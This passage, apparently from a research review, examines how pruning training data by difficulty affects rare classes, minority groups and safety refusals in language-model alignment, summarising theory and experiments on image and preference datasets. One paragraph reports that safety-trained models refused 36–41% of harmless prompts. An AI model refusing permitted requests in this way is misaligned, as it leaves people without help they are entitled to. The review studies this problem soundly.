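The benefit of keep-hard also depends on how closely the probe matches the teacher. If the angle between their weights is 10°, they disagree on only 5.6% of inputs, but when data is very plentiful, the student gains nothing from pruning the dataset to below 24% of its examples. At 20°, they disagree on 11% of inputs and the limit is 46%.

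In this theory, hard examples are common and the easiest ones are rare. The inputs follow a bell curve centered on the boundary, so with a perfect probe about 16% of examples lie within 0.2 standard deviations of it, while fewer than 5% lie more than 2 standard deviations away. Because one rule determines every label, a student that has learned the rule can infer the label of any deleted example. The theory therefore cannot predict what happens to a small group of requests that needs its own response. Real datasets do contain such groups, and on ImageNet every pruning score that Sorscher and colleagues tested made the imbalance between classes worse.

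### When each pruning rule wins

The perceptron theory assumes correct labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, by Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, allows the labels to be wrong as well as the scores. It uses three directions in the space of inputs:

- w_* determines the true label of an input x, which is sign(x·w_*).
- w_g determines the label that the training data give it, sign(x·w_g).
- w_o determines its margin for pruning, t = x·w_o.

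A pruning function q(t) equals 1 if the developer keeps the example and 0 otherwise. The developer keeps examples with |t| ≥ α under the keep-easy rule and those with |t| ≤ α under the keep-hard rule. A stricter version of either rule also discards examples whose training label differs from the pruner's label, sign(x·w_o). The final model is linear, and the inputs are again drawn randomly from a bell curve.

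The main theorem compares pruning rules that keep the same fraction of the dataset when data is plentiful. If both the labels and the pruner are almost perfect, keep-hard gives the lowest error of all possible rules. If the pruner is almost perfect but the labels are not, keep-easy gives the lowest error.

Wrong labels favor keep-easy because they cluster near the boundary. With a perfect pruner, the probability that an example with margin t has the wrong label is

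Φ(−|t| / tan θ),

where θ is the angle between w_g and w_*, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, which corresponds to an angle of 18°. At a margin of 0.1, 38% of labels are wrong, but at a margin of 1 only 0.1% are. A keep-hard rule would fill the dataset with errors.

*Hard Way, The Only Way*, a follow-up by Dohmatob, adds exact quantities for correctly labeled data. When examples far outnumber the N input dimensions, the best rule keeps only about 2N of them, in a thin band near the boundary but not on it. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, it keeps about 2,000. By the paper's formulas, the model's error would be about 0.23%, compared with 0.27% under plain keep-hard and 2.4% after training on everything. When dimensions far outnumber examples, the best rule keeps the easiest 54%, if the pruner is accurate.

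| Data | Training labels | Pruner | Best rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Accurate | Accurate | Keep hard | *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* and *Hard Way, The Only Way* |
| Plentiful | Inaccurate | Accurate | Keep easy | *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* |
| Scarce | Accurate | Accurate | Keep the easiest 54% | *Hard Way, The Only Way* |
| Scarce | Accurate | Poor | Keep everything | *Hard Way, The Only Way* |

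Most developers score data with a model that has already trained on it. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) covers that case and finds that training on only the large-margin examples can still beat training on the full dataset.

However, pruning is not always worthwhile. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated keep-hard and random pruning with 100 or 5,000 examples and with accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in every case except the one with 5,000 examples and accurate labels, where pruning did better.

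Experiments on ImageNet replaced the original labels with labels from a model. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard examples worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

The researchers also applied the theory to published results on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 59,000 gave an average score of 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the whole pool. A separate study found that more data generally helped on the hardest questions, where the model scored 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples, 52.1% after 10,000 and 64.9% after about a million. The training sets came from different sources, and training on one with 114,000 examples gave a score of only 47.9%, so quantity was not the only factor.

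Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the same model as a good source of labels for most questions but a poor one for the hardest. If they are right, a pruning rule chosen for its average score may be the wrong one for a difficult minority of cases. Safety data pose a further problem because both theorems about plentiful data require an accurate pruner, and a reward or scoring model is likely to be least accurate on unusual requests.

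### Does refusal carry over to rare requests?

Feldman's definition of memorization also gives the condition under which deletion is harmless. Rearranged, it becomes

P(wrong on i without i) = P(wrong on i with i) + mem(i).

Feldman's penalty for removing a rare example applies in full only when the rest of the data give no information about the right response, which is seldom true of refusals. A model that declines to write a phishing email to a bank's customers will probably also decline to write one to the members of a beekeeping club. If a model trained only on common refusals already declines a rare harmful request 95% of the time, training on the missing example could raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

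Experiments support the idea that refusal generalizes easily to new harmful prompts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of harmless instructions and harmful prompts, with the same refusal as the answer to every harmful prompt. Within about 100 training steps, the model gave that refusal almost word for word to harmful prompts, including ones it had not seen in training.

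A small number of examples may be enough for safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 10 examples could activate refusal in reasoning models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 selected examples gave about the same safety scores as the full set of 40,000.

If so little data can teach a general refusal rule, then losing the rare refusals may often do no harm. The same evidence gives less reason to worry that keep-hard rules might discard so many common refusals as easy that the model never learns to refuse.

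But held-out prompts usually come from the same collection as the training prompts, so most of them are of common kinds. A model could fail on every rare kind and still score well. Zhang and colleagues also got nearly the same learning curve when they replaced the refusal with a fluent sentence unrelated to safety. The model apparently learned to recognize a class of prompts and attach a fixed output to it. If so, it will give that output only when it can tell that a request belongs to the class.

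### Where a general rule would fall short

A model may not recognize a harmful request that it has to infer from scattered fragments of text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both had a perfect safety score when the harmful request was stated directly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer it. A rare training example of an inferred request could therefore teach a model something that many direct examples do not.

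*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that models are more likely to produce unsafe content in languages with little training data. It also describes worse performance on messages in Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet, even when the models seemed to understand what the user meant. A model may therefore understand a request and still not apply the behavior it learned in English.

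Refusals learned in conversation may not carry over to other kinds of work. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three commercial models with tool access made a tool call for 21.3–44.1% of harmful requests. Of the responses that followed, 36.5–77.9% were harmful. These rates do not prove that the tools caused the failures, but they are a reason to treat tool use as a separate category when deciding which examples a general rule already covers.

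Models also need examples that show where a broad rule stops applying. The two safety-trained models in the study of scattered fragments refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless test prompts, up from 1.6% before safety training. The models that learned to refuse from 10 examples also refused too many harmless prompts, particularly when all 10 examples were harmful.

Deleting the teacher's moon-theft role-play from the training data could therefore do more damage than deleting another jailbreak, because the general rule leads the model toward the wrong response. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) distinguishes learning which requests to refuse within a topic from learning to refuse broad categories of harm. A model that is allowed to explain how bank cards work but must not help someone get a neighbor's PIN needs examples of both kinds of request.

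Some safe responses depend on a fact that the model cannot get from a rule about when to refuse. The parent who asks about fever syrup needs a warning about the cold remedy, and a refusal would withhold it. Language models often lack such rare knowledge. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Feldman's argument applies much more directly here than to refusals, because a model cannot learn what is in the cold remedy from thousands of examples about other medicines. If the model did not learn this fact before alignment, the deleted example may have been its only chance to learn it.

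Finally, later training can erase the general rule. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models further on ordinary tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the most durable results came from a method they had developed, which replaces stock refusals with explanations specific to each request. Even with this method, the share of harmful responses rose from 10.5% to 70.1%. A developer who deletes rare refusal examples because the model already refuses such requests is relying on a behavior that the next round of training may remove.

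## Image classification experiments that measure the worst classes

Images in classification datasets are labeled by class, so researchers can prune the data, retrain a network and measure how accuracy changes for each class. Most pruning studies report only average accuracy, which can hide failure on a single class. In a dataset with 100 classes of equal size, misclassifying every image in one class lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point, while worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class that the network handles worst, drops to zero.

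### Which classes lose their images

Vysogorets and colleagues compared pruning methods by worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They also measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes and the standard deviation of accuracy across classes. For each dataset, they trained a preliminary network, used it to choose which images to keep, and trained a new network on those images. They averaged each result over three runs.

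The experiments compared six pruning methods. EL2N, GraNd and forgetting counts kept the hardest images. The others were dynamic uncertainty, random pruning as the control, and CoreSet, which chose images that together covered the variety in the dataset.

Dynamic uncertainty is the closest of these methods to pruning hard examples, because it discards both images that the network never learns and images that it learns at once. It arguably had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but did very badly on all three class measures. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, some classes had no images left, whereas random pruning would have left about 50 of the 500 in each class. Under heavy pruning, it removed the most images from classes that a network trained on all the data already classified poorly. The researchers concluded that it probably sacrificed accuracy on those classes and did well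 on the easier ones.

The keep-hard methods generally removed more images from easy classes, which one might expect to help the difficult ones. The following table gives average accuracy and then worst-class accuracy, in percent, after training on half of each dataset. The last row is DRoP (distributionally robust pruning), a method that Vysogorets and colleagues designed.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
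|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.8 / 84.8 | 70.0 / 35.8 | 61.6 / 17.8 |
| Random half | 89.6 / 80.1 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 53.6 / 10.0 |
| Half chosen by GraNd | 91.9 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 48.7 / 12.4 |
| Half chosen by forgetting | 91.5 / 84.2 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
| Half chosen by DRoP | 89.5 / 85.9 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 51.3 / 20.0 |

With half the data, pruning by GraNd or forgetting scores mostly gave slightly higher worst-class accuracy than random pruning, but lower than training on the full dataset. With 30% of the data, GraNd did much worse than random pruning. Its worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 12.3%, compared with 24.7% for a random subset. A developer would have noticed this failure because average accuracy was also far lower, at 40.4% compared with 59.1%. The damage from pruning by dynamic uncertainty was harder to see because average accuracy stayed high.

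Small differences in worst-class accuracy mean little. The researchers set aside half of the test images for validation, which left about 50 per class in CIFAR-100, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. The gap between 31.7% and 30.1% is less than one image, while the gap between DRoP and everything else is about five images.

### A model with two classes

To explain why keep-hard methods rarely help the worst class, Vysogorets and colleagues analyzed a very simple classification problem. Each example is a single number x. In the narrow class, x follows a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. In the wide class, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. The classes are equally common, and the classifier assigns every number above a threshold t to the wide class. The error rates are

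error(narrow) = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

error(wide) = Φ(t − 1),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Average error is lowest where the two bell curves cross, at t = −0.17. The narrow class then has an error of 4.8% and the wide class 12.1%, for an average of 8.5%. Moving the threshold to the left helps the wide class and hurts the narrow one, so the larger of the two errors is smallest when they are equal. That happens when t is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

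(t + 1) / 0.5 = 1 − t, so t = −1/3.

Both errors are then 9.1%. The worst class improves by three percentage points, and the average gets worse by less than one.

Ordinary training minimizes average error, so on balanced data it puts the threshold near −0.17. A developer can move the threshold by changing the class proportions. The point t = −1/3 is the same number of standard deviations from both class means, and the narrow class has half the standard deviation of the wide one, so its bell curve is exactly twice as high there. If the narrow class is half as common as the wide class in the training data, the curves weighted by class frequency cross at −1/3, and ordinary training finds that threshold. To halve the balanced dataset and get these proportions, the developer would keep one third of the narrow class and two thirds of the wide class.

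The examples to keep within each class have to be chosen at random, because random selection changes only the weight of each bell curve, while a difficulty score also changes its shape. Vysogorets and colleagues showed this with a version of a method from Sorscher and colleagues that discards the examples closest to the mean of their class, which are the easiest. Halving the data this way discards everything within about 0.46 of either mean. That leaves 36% of the narrow class and 64% of the wide class, which is close to the ideal proportions, but the threshold stays at −0.17. The classifier already got all the discarded examples right. The ones it gets wrong are still there, and the same threshold minimizes their number.

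The next table compares these options when data are plentiful. The figures in the third and last rows are calculated from the model's formulas.

| Training data | Narrow class kept | Wide class kept | Threshold | Narrow error | Wide error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Hardest half | 36% | 64% | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Random, same shares as the hardest half | 36% | 64% | −0.31 | 8.3% | 9.5% |
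| Random, ideal shares | 33% | 67% | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Random, shares set by class error | 29% | 71% | −0.39 | 11.1% | 8.2% |

A keep-easy rule does worse in the same model. If the developer keeps only the examples within 0.46 of their class mean, 64% of the narrow class remains but only 36% of the wide class. No training examples remain between −0.54 and 0.54, so every threshold in that range classifies the remaining data perfectly. A threshold at 0, the middle of the range, would misclassify 2.3% of the full narrow class and 15.9% of the full wide class. The developer could not detect these errors from the pruned data.

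### Quotas for each class

Classes of photographs do not have a single standard deviation that a developer can look up. DRoP uses error rates instead, on the grounds that a class with a wider spread usually has more errors. The share of class k to keep is

d_k = d(1 − r_k) / Z,

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, r_k is the preliminary network's accuracy on class k in a validation set, and Z is the network's average error, weighted by class size. If three equally large classes have error rates of 10%, 20% and 60% and the developer wants half of the data, DRoP keeps 17%, 33% and 100% of them. When the formula asks for more than 100% of a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the others. Within each class it chooses at random.

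Error rates are an imperfect guide to how much of each class to keep. In the two-class model, the narrow class has an error of 4.8% and the wide class 12.1%, so DRoP keeps 2.5 times as large a share of the wide class, although the ideal ratio is 2. The narrow class then becomes the worse one (last row of the table above), but its error of 11.1% is still lower than the wide class's earlier 12.1%.

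Pruning CIFAR-100 to half its size with DRoP raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3%. Average accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points, but training on a random half lowered it by 5.2, so most of the drop came from having less data. With 80% of TinyImageNet, DRoP's quotas made no useful difference. Worst-class accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 17.3% for random pruning and 17.8% for the full dataset.

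Random selection within classes mattered too. When the researchers combined DRoP's quotas with GraNd scores to select half of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 30.1%, slightly below GraNd alone. They also kept the class proportions that GraNd or forgetting scores had produced, but chose examples at random within each class. This often beat the original method, as the two-class model predicts.

Worst-class accuracy can also improve without deleting data. Training on all of CIFAR-100 with a method that gives more weight to classes with high error raised it by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for DRoP with half the data. Some of DRoP's advantage therefore probably comes from shifting training toward difficult classes. But using the reweighted network to compute EL2N scores for pruning produced some of the worst disparities in the study.

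Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, changed the quotas during training. Their method recalculates them after every epoch and makes the number of images from each class proportional to

√(p_j E_j),

where p_j is the class's share of the full dataset and E_j is the total loss on the images just used from it. If two classes are equally large and one has four times the loss, it gets twice as many images. Within each class the method favors images with a high loss, but it caps the loss at the highest value recorded before training so that mislabeled images do not dominate. With 10% of the data per epoch, accuracy on imbalanced datasets was more than 1% better than after training on everything, and training was 8.69 times as fast on average.

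With RCAP, an image left out of one epoch can return in the next, so a rare example may still contribute to training, whereas pruning before training removes it permanently.

### Light pruning

Two studies found little or no harm to weak classes, and both kept most of the data. Sorscher and colleagues trained one network on all of ImageNet and others on 80% of it, chosen by EL2N, by memorization or by a score that needs no labels. With all three methods, accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes stayed close to that of the network trained on all the data. The classes with the lowest accuracy did worse after pruning, an effect the researchers described as small but systematic.

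Pruning by score makes ImageNet's classes more unequal in size. In many classes most images have very low scores, and in others most have very high scores, so removing images from either end of the ranking mainly shrinks certain classes. For their ImageNet experiments, the researchers therefore guaranteed each class at least half of the images it would have kept if every class had been pruned equally. When 80% of ImageNet is kept, this guarantees each class roughly 500 images. If the guarantee also applied to the per-class check, it would help explain why the weakest classes lost so little.

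In the other study, by Pote and colleagues (2023), classes with low accuracy improved when EL2N pruning kept 80–90% of the data, as Vysogorets and colleagues describe it. This is plausible for a rule that keeps hard examples, because light pruning removes mostly easy images from easy classes and leaves the difficult classes almost intact.

However, the benefit is not reliable. In Vysogorets and colleagues' own experiments with 80% of the data, GraNd raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 35.8% to 39.0% but lowered it on TinyImageNet from 17.8% to 15.8%. Forgetting lowered it on both. Neither contrary study tested removing the hardest 20%, and neither contradicts the finding that heavy pruning can eliminate classes.

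### Groups inside a class

Pruning can remove nearly all of a small group within a class while keeping most of the class's images. Waterbirds, a dataset often used to study this problem, has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. In its training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can classify most images correctly from the background alone, but it then fails on the exceptions, such as a landbird over a lake. This misleading link between bird and background is called a spurious correlation. Researchers measure its effect by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

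In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) pruned ten such datasets, eight of images and two of text. They used five scores and compared keeping the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring ones, the middle of the ranking, a sample from every score level, and a random subset. They took equal proportions from each class so that harm to a group would not simply reflect the loss of its class.

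The experiments first tested whether difficulty scores pick out minority groups. On Waterbirds, ranking by forgetting counts identified minority-group examples with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. EL2N also did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison. These groups therefore tend to rank as hard, although many ordinary examples do too. Scores based on an image's distance from the center of a cluster were close to chance on the more realistic datasets.

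The effect on the trained models depended on the dataset. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent, for five of the ten datasets when the researchers kept 40% of the data by EL2N score:

| Dataset | Random | Keep-hard | Keep-easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| MetaShift (animals against different backgrounds) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| CelebA (celebrities' hair color) | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 |
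| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

Keep-easy was worse than random pruning on nine of the ten datasets, which is the most direct evidence so far that removing hard examples harms minority groups. The exception was CelebA, where keep-easy beat random pruning by 20 percentage points. Keep-hard beat random pruning on six datasets, tied on one and was worse on three.

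Those three include both text datasets, on which random pruning beat keeping either end of the EL2N ranking by at least 14 percentage points. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule for text, but they are a reason not to assume that keeping hard examples will protect rare requests in alignment data. The choice of score also mattered. Ranking CivilComments by distance from a cluster center instead, and keeping the easy end, gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.3%, slightly better than random pruning.

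Keep-hard also had to retain more than about 10% of the data for Waterbirds, and more than about 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments, to help the worst group. Below those sizes, the smallest keep-hard subsets had a better mix of groups than random subsets but produced less accurate models. Keeping easy examples usually gave better average accuracy at these sizes, but worst-group accuracy stayed well below that of random pruning.

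To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the group labels to build subsets that had the same number of examples from each group and differed only in which examples they took. Choosing the hardest examples in every group gave worse results than choosing at random or taking the easiest, perhaps because the hardest include labeling errors or cases too strange to teach anything general. Leaving out the top 3% of the ranking improved worst-group accuracy for the smallest subsets of Waterbirds and MetaShift, even though it removed some minority-group examples. A developer who keeps the right number of unusual refusals could therefore still keep the wrong ones.

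*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) argues that EL2N and other common scores give inconsistent results because the methods that use them were designed to preserve average accuracy.

Pruning can help minority groups when developers design it to do so. On Waterbirds, DRoP set quotas for groups instead of classes and significantly improved worst-group accuracy, to about the level of more complicated methods that train on the full dataset. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* proposes removing the training examples responsible for errors on the worst group. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (Zayed et al., 2023) used text datasets that included altered copies of each example, for instance with "he" changed to "she". On three datasets, pruning both the originals and the copies and training on no more than half of the examples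 gave fairer classifiers than training on all of the examples.

### From image classes to refusals

An image classifier trained without any images of a class cannot learn to predict that class. Removing every example of one kind of harmful request from a language model's training data is less drastic, because the model still learns to refuse from other requests. The loss of whole classes in CIFAR-100 shows that a pruning rule can eliminate a category while average accuracy stays high, but the effect on a language model's behavior would probably be less severe.

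The groups in Waterbirds are a closer match. A landbird over a lake has the same label as thousands of other landbirds, but its background is typical of waterbirds. The teacher's moon-theft role-play is a similar exception because it is a harmless request worded like a jailbreak. If a keep-easy rule removes such exceptions, the model can learn the misleading pattern because nothing in the remaining data contradicts it.

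Even that comparison is limited, because the image experiments used categories that someone had already labeled, but an alignment dataset may have no label that separates questions about burning charcoal indoors from other questions about heating. Quotas for "refuse" and "comply" would not protect the charcoal questions, just as equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds did not protect the birds on unusual backgrounds. CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images in each class, whereas a rare kind of refusal may have three examples, too few to estimate the error rate used to set a quota.

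Worst-class accuracy gives a small class as much influence as a large one, which is useful for rare requests, but it does not measure harm. The class with the lowest accuracy may be one where mistakes hardly matter, such as requests for poems.

DRoP's formula could delete a safety category because the model handles it well. If the preliminary model correctly answered every validation question about burning charcoal indoors, the category's error rate would be zero, and so would its quota. A minimum share for each category, like the one Sorscher and colleagues used for ImageNet, would prevent this.

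## Experiments that prune preference data

Preference pairs seldom have labels for the kind of situation they cover, so researchers who prune them tend to measure the trained model's overall chat quality. Only a few also test whether the model resists attacks or refuses harmless requests.

### Removing the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues tested keep-easy pruning on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All four had learned to chat from demonstrations but had not yet trained on preferences. The researchers used two datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, and a smaller, cleaner collection from Argilla, with about 7,000. They ranked the pairs by validation loss and trained each model in three ways:

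- on all the pairs in random order, which is ordinary DPO
- on all the pairs, from easiest to hardest
- on the easiest pairs only, in random order, without the hardest 50% of UltraFeedback or the hardest 40% of the Argilla data

They repeated each run with three random seeds. For each of 805 prompts, a reward model compared each trained model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won.

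All four models performed better on both datasets when trained without the hard pairs. With those pairs removed, the order of the easy ones made little difference. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% overall. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other two settings, so the comparison did not favor pruning. However, none of the three settings trained on a random half of the data as a control. The best evidence that the hard pairs themselves lowered performance is that win rates fell when those pairs came at the end of an ordered run.

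Gao and colleagues tested simpler explanations for that fall. It still occurred when they swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, mixed random pairs into every batch so that the model kept seeing easy examples, or changed the learning rate.

A separate comparison on UltraFeedback used a reward model to correct labels that conflicted with its scores. This raised the Mistral model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 15.1% to 15.4%, while removing the hardest half of the examples raised it to 27.1%. A reward model misses some errors and introduces others, but if wrong labels had caused most of the harm, correcting them should have helped more.

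Without the adjustment for length, pruning raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama. With the adjustment, the gains were smaller, at 12.0 percentage points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favors long answers. For this comparison, they also took the ordinary DPO figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

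Larger models did best when trained on a larger share of the data. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, from easiest to hardest, with ten runs for each size. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best stopping point, which was 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. The exact figures depend on the choice of curve, but the trend fits the researchers' explanation that the hardest pairs are beyond a model's capacity.

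A threshold chosen for one model can therefore be wrong for another. If a correct but unusual refusal ranked three quarters of the way up the difficulty scale, the 3-billion-parameter model's threshold would remove it, but the 14-billion-parameter model's would keep it.

### What the hard pairs contained

The earlier examples of harder Argilla pairs included correctly labeled arithmetic and translation tasks, and two of the three hardest seemed to have the wrong label. The pairs from around the 60% point of the ranking also included a logic question about whether cheerleaders at a sporting event could be lying down in a locker room.

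Style also affected how hard a pair was. In the World Cup pair, one of the hardest, the preferred response had much the same gushing tone as the rejected baby talk in the easiest pairs. A model that has learned from other pairs to avoid this tone will get that pair badly wrong, even if it knows about football tickets. Similarly, a model could misjudge a rare pair in which the preferred response is a refusal if most preferred responses in the dataset comply.

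None of the nine pairs printed in the paper is about safety, and it reports no test of refusals or harmful responses, so its results don't show whether the pruned models became less safe.

### The loss in mathematics

Mathematics is the closest thing to a lost behavior in these experiments. Gao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the models' scores, in percent, after training on UltraFeedback.

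| Model | Before DPO | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Ordinary DPO had already lowered the Mistral model's score by 10 points, and pruning lowered it by another 16. When the researchers kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6%, recovering most of the loss from pruning.

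This loss would have been easy to miss in the overall results. The Mistral model trained on the easiest half averaged 67.2% on the evaluation's five other tests, which cover knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Its chat win rate also more than doubled.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. Mathematical pairs tend to be hard, so the rule removed many of them. The test also requires the final number to follow a row of hash signs, and the pruned model often found the right answer but gave it in a conversational style. Some of the 16-point drop may therefore reflect a failure to use the required format rather than a loss of mathematical ability, but the paper does not report how much came from each cause. The extra tenth of the data could have restored either the format or the ability.

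Safety tests can have the same problem. An automatic checker that looks for a standard refusal phrase will count a model that declines with different wording as having complied.

The other models were less affected. Qwen and Gemma scored within 2.4 points of ordinary DPO. Llama scored 6 points lower, but it scored 47.8% and 44.6% with two other training methods that used all the pairs, so a drop of that size can occur without pruning. Only one of the four models had a large loss, and without a comparison to training on a random half of the pairs, it is unclear how much of that loss came from removing the hard ones.

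Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for rare refusals, because it is a large category with its own benchmarks, and even heavy pruning usually leaves some math examples.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, as measured by a preference-trained Llama model. They applied this to four datasets: SHP (385,000 human-labeled pairs) and three synthetic ones, Skywork (77,000), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000).

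They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the selected pairs and tested it on RewardBench. Each prompt in this benchmark comes with a better and a worse response, and the reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on the Safety and Reasoning sections.

| Dataset | Safety: all pairs | Safety: random 10% | Safety: hardest 10% | Reasoning: all pairs | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: hardest 10% |
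|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 79.1 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Skywork | 80.1 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| RLHFlow | 80.8 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 |

On every dataset, training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave better Safety accuracy than training on a random tenth, by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points, and better accuracy than training on the full dataset. This is evidence that difficult pairs are not mostly noise, at least for teaching a model to judge safety.

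Reasoning accuracy fell on all four datasets. The largest drop was on Skywork, from 83.5% to 61.4%, but training on a random tenth of the data gave only 63.4%, so about 20 of the 22 points came from having less data. The harm from the selection rule itself is clearer on RLHFlow, where training on the hardest tenth lowered accuracy by more than 7 points, compared with less than 2 for a random tenth.

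Skywork also shows how an average score can hide a loss in one category. Its overall RewardBench score fell only from 78.1% to 75.9% because gains in Safety and in difficult chat questions offset much of the loss in Reasoning.

Keeping even fewer pairs removed the benefit. When Qi and colleagues cut SHP to its hardest 5%, Safety accuracy dropped to 61.8%, almost 19 points below the result for 10%. Chat accuracy fell by 13 points and Reasoning by less than 1. The small number of pairs doesn't fully explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and only 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback gave 76.3%. The rule takes pairs with the most negative gaps first, so the hardest 5% may contain a particularly high share of labeling errors. The researchers did not report results for a random 5%, which could help settle the question.

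These results are also for a reward model, which only compares finished responses. Scoring a refusal above a harmful answer is useful, but another model still has to learn to write the refusal. Qi and colleagues did train a chat model on their subsets with DPO, and they evaluated it on general instructions. The model trained on the hardest tenth of the data beat the one trained on a random tenth by about 1 percentage point in length-adjusted win rate. They did not report the chat model's attack success rate or how often it refused harmless requests.

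### How opposite cuts can both help

Qi and colleagues include a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but their description does not match the original method. They describe selecting pairs with a large margin under the model and low uncertainty in a reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss and do not use reward-model uncertainty. Keeping hard pairs outperforms the baseline, but because of this mismatch, the result may not be a direct comparison between keeping hard pairs and keeping easy ones.

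Qi and colleagues also kept less data, 10% under every rule, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% or more and warned that keeping very little limits training to the simplest examples. The baseline is therefore better read as a separate keep-easy rule. It still scored 0.3 to 2.1 points higher on Safety than a random 10% on all four datasets, so in this experiment keeping either end of the ranking was no worse for safety than random selection.

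Both groups used UltraFeedback. If their difficulty rankings agreed, Gao and colleagues would have discarded every pair that Qi and colleagues kept. The results conflict less than this suggests, because training on the hardest tenth of this dataset only matched training on all of it in length-adjusted win rate (18.4% for both). The chat models had also first been trained on different demonstrations, and a pair that is too hard for one may be useful to the other.

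The rankings also probably don't agree, because Gao and colleagues scored the pairs with versions of the model they were training, while Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had finished its preference training.

Scores from reward models differ even more. *Less is More* (2025), a study that favors pairs with large margins, found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those from an external reward model. Pairs with a high implicit margin had external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. By contrast, the implicit margins from two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, agreed closely. Two rules that both keep large-margin pairs may therefore keep very different data if they measure the margin differently.

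Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also found that the two kinds of margin often give contradictory verdicts on the same data. Their solution is to combine them. They estimate how far a model's current implicit margin is from the target set by the external margin, and select pairs with much left to learn. In simplified form, the score is

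potential = external margin − implicit margin.

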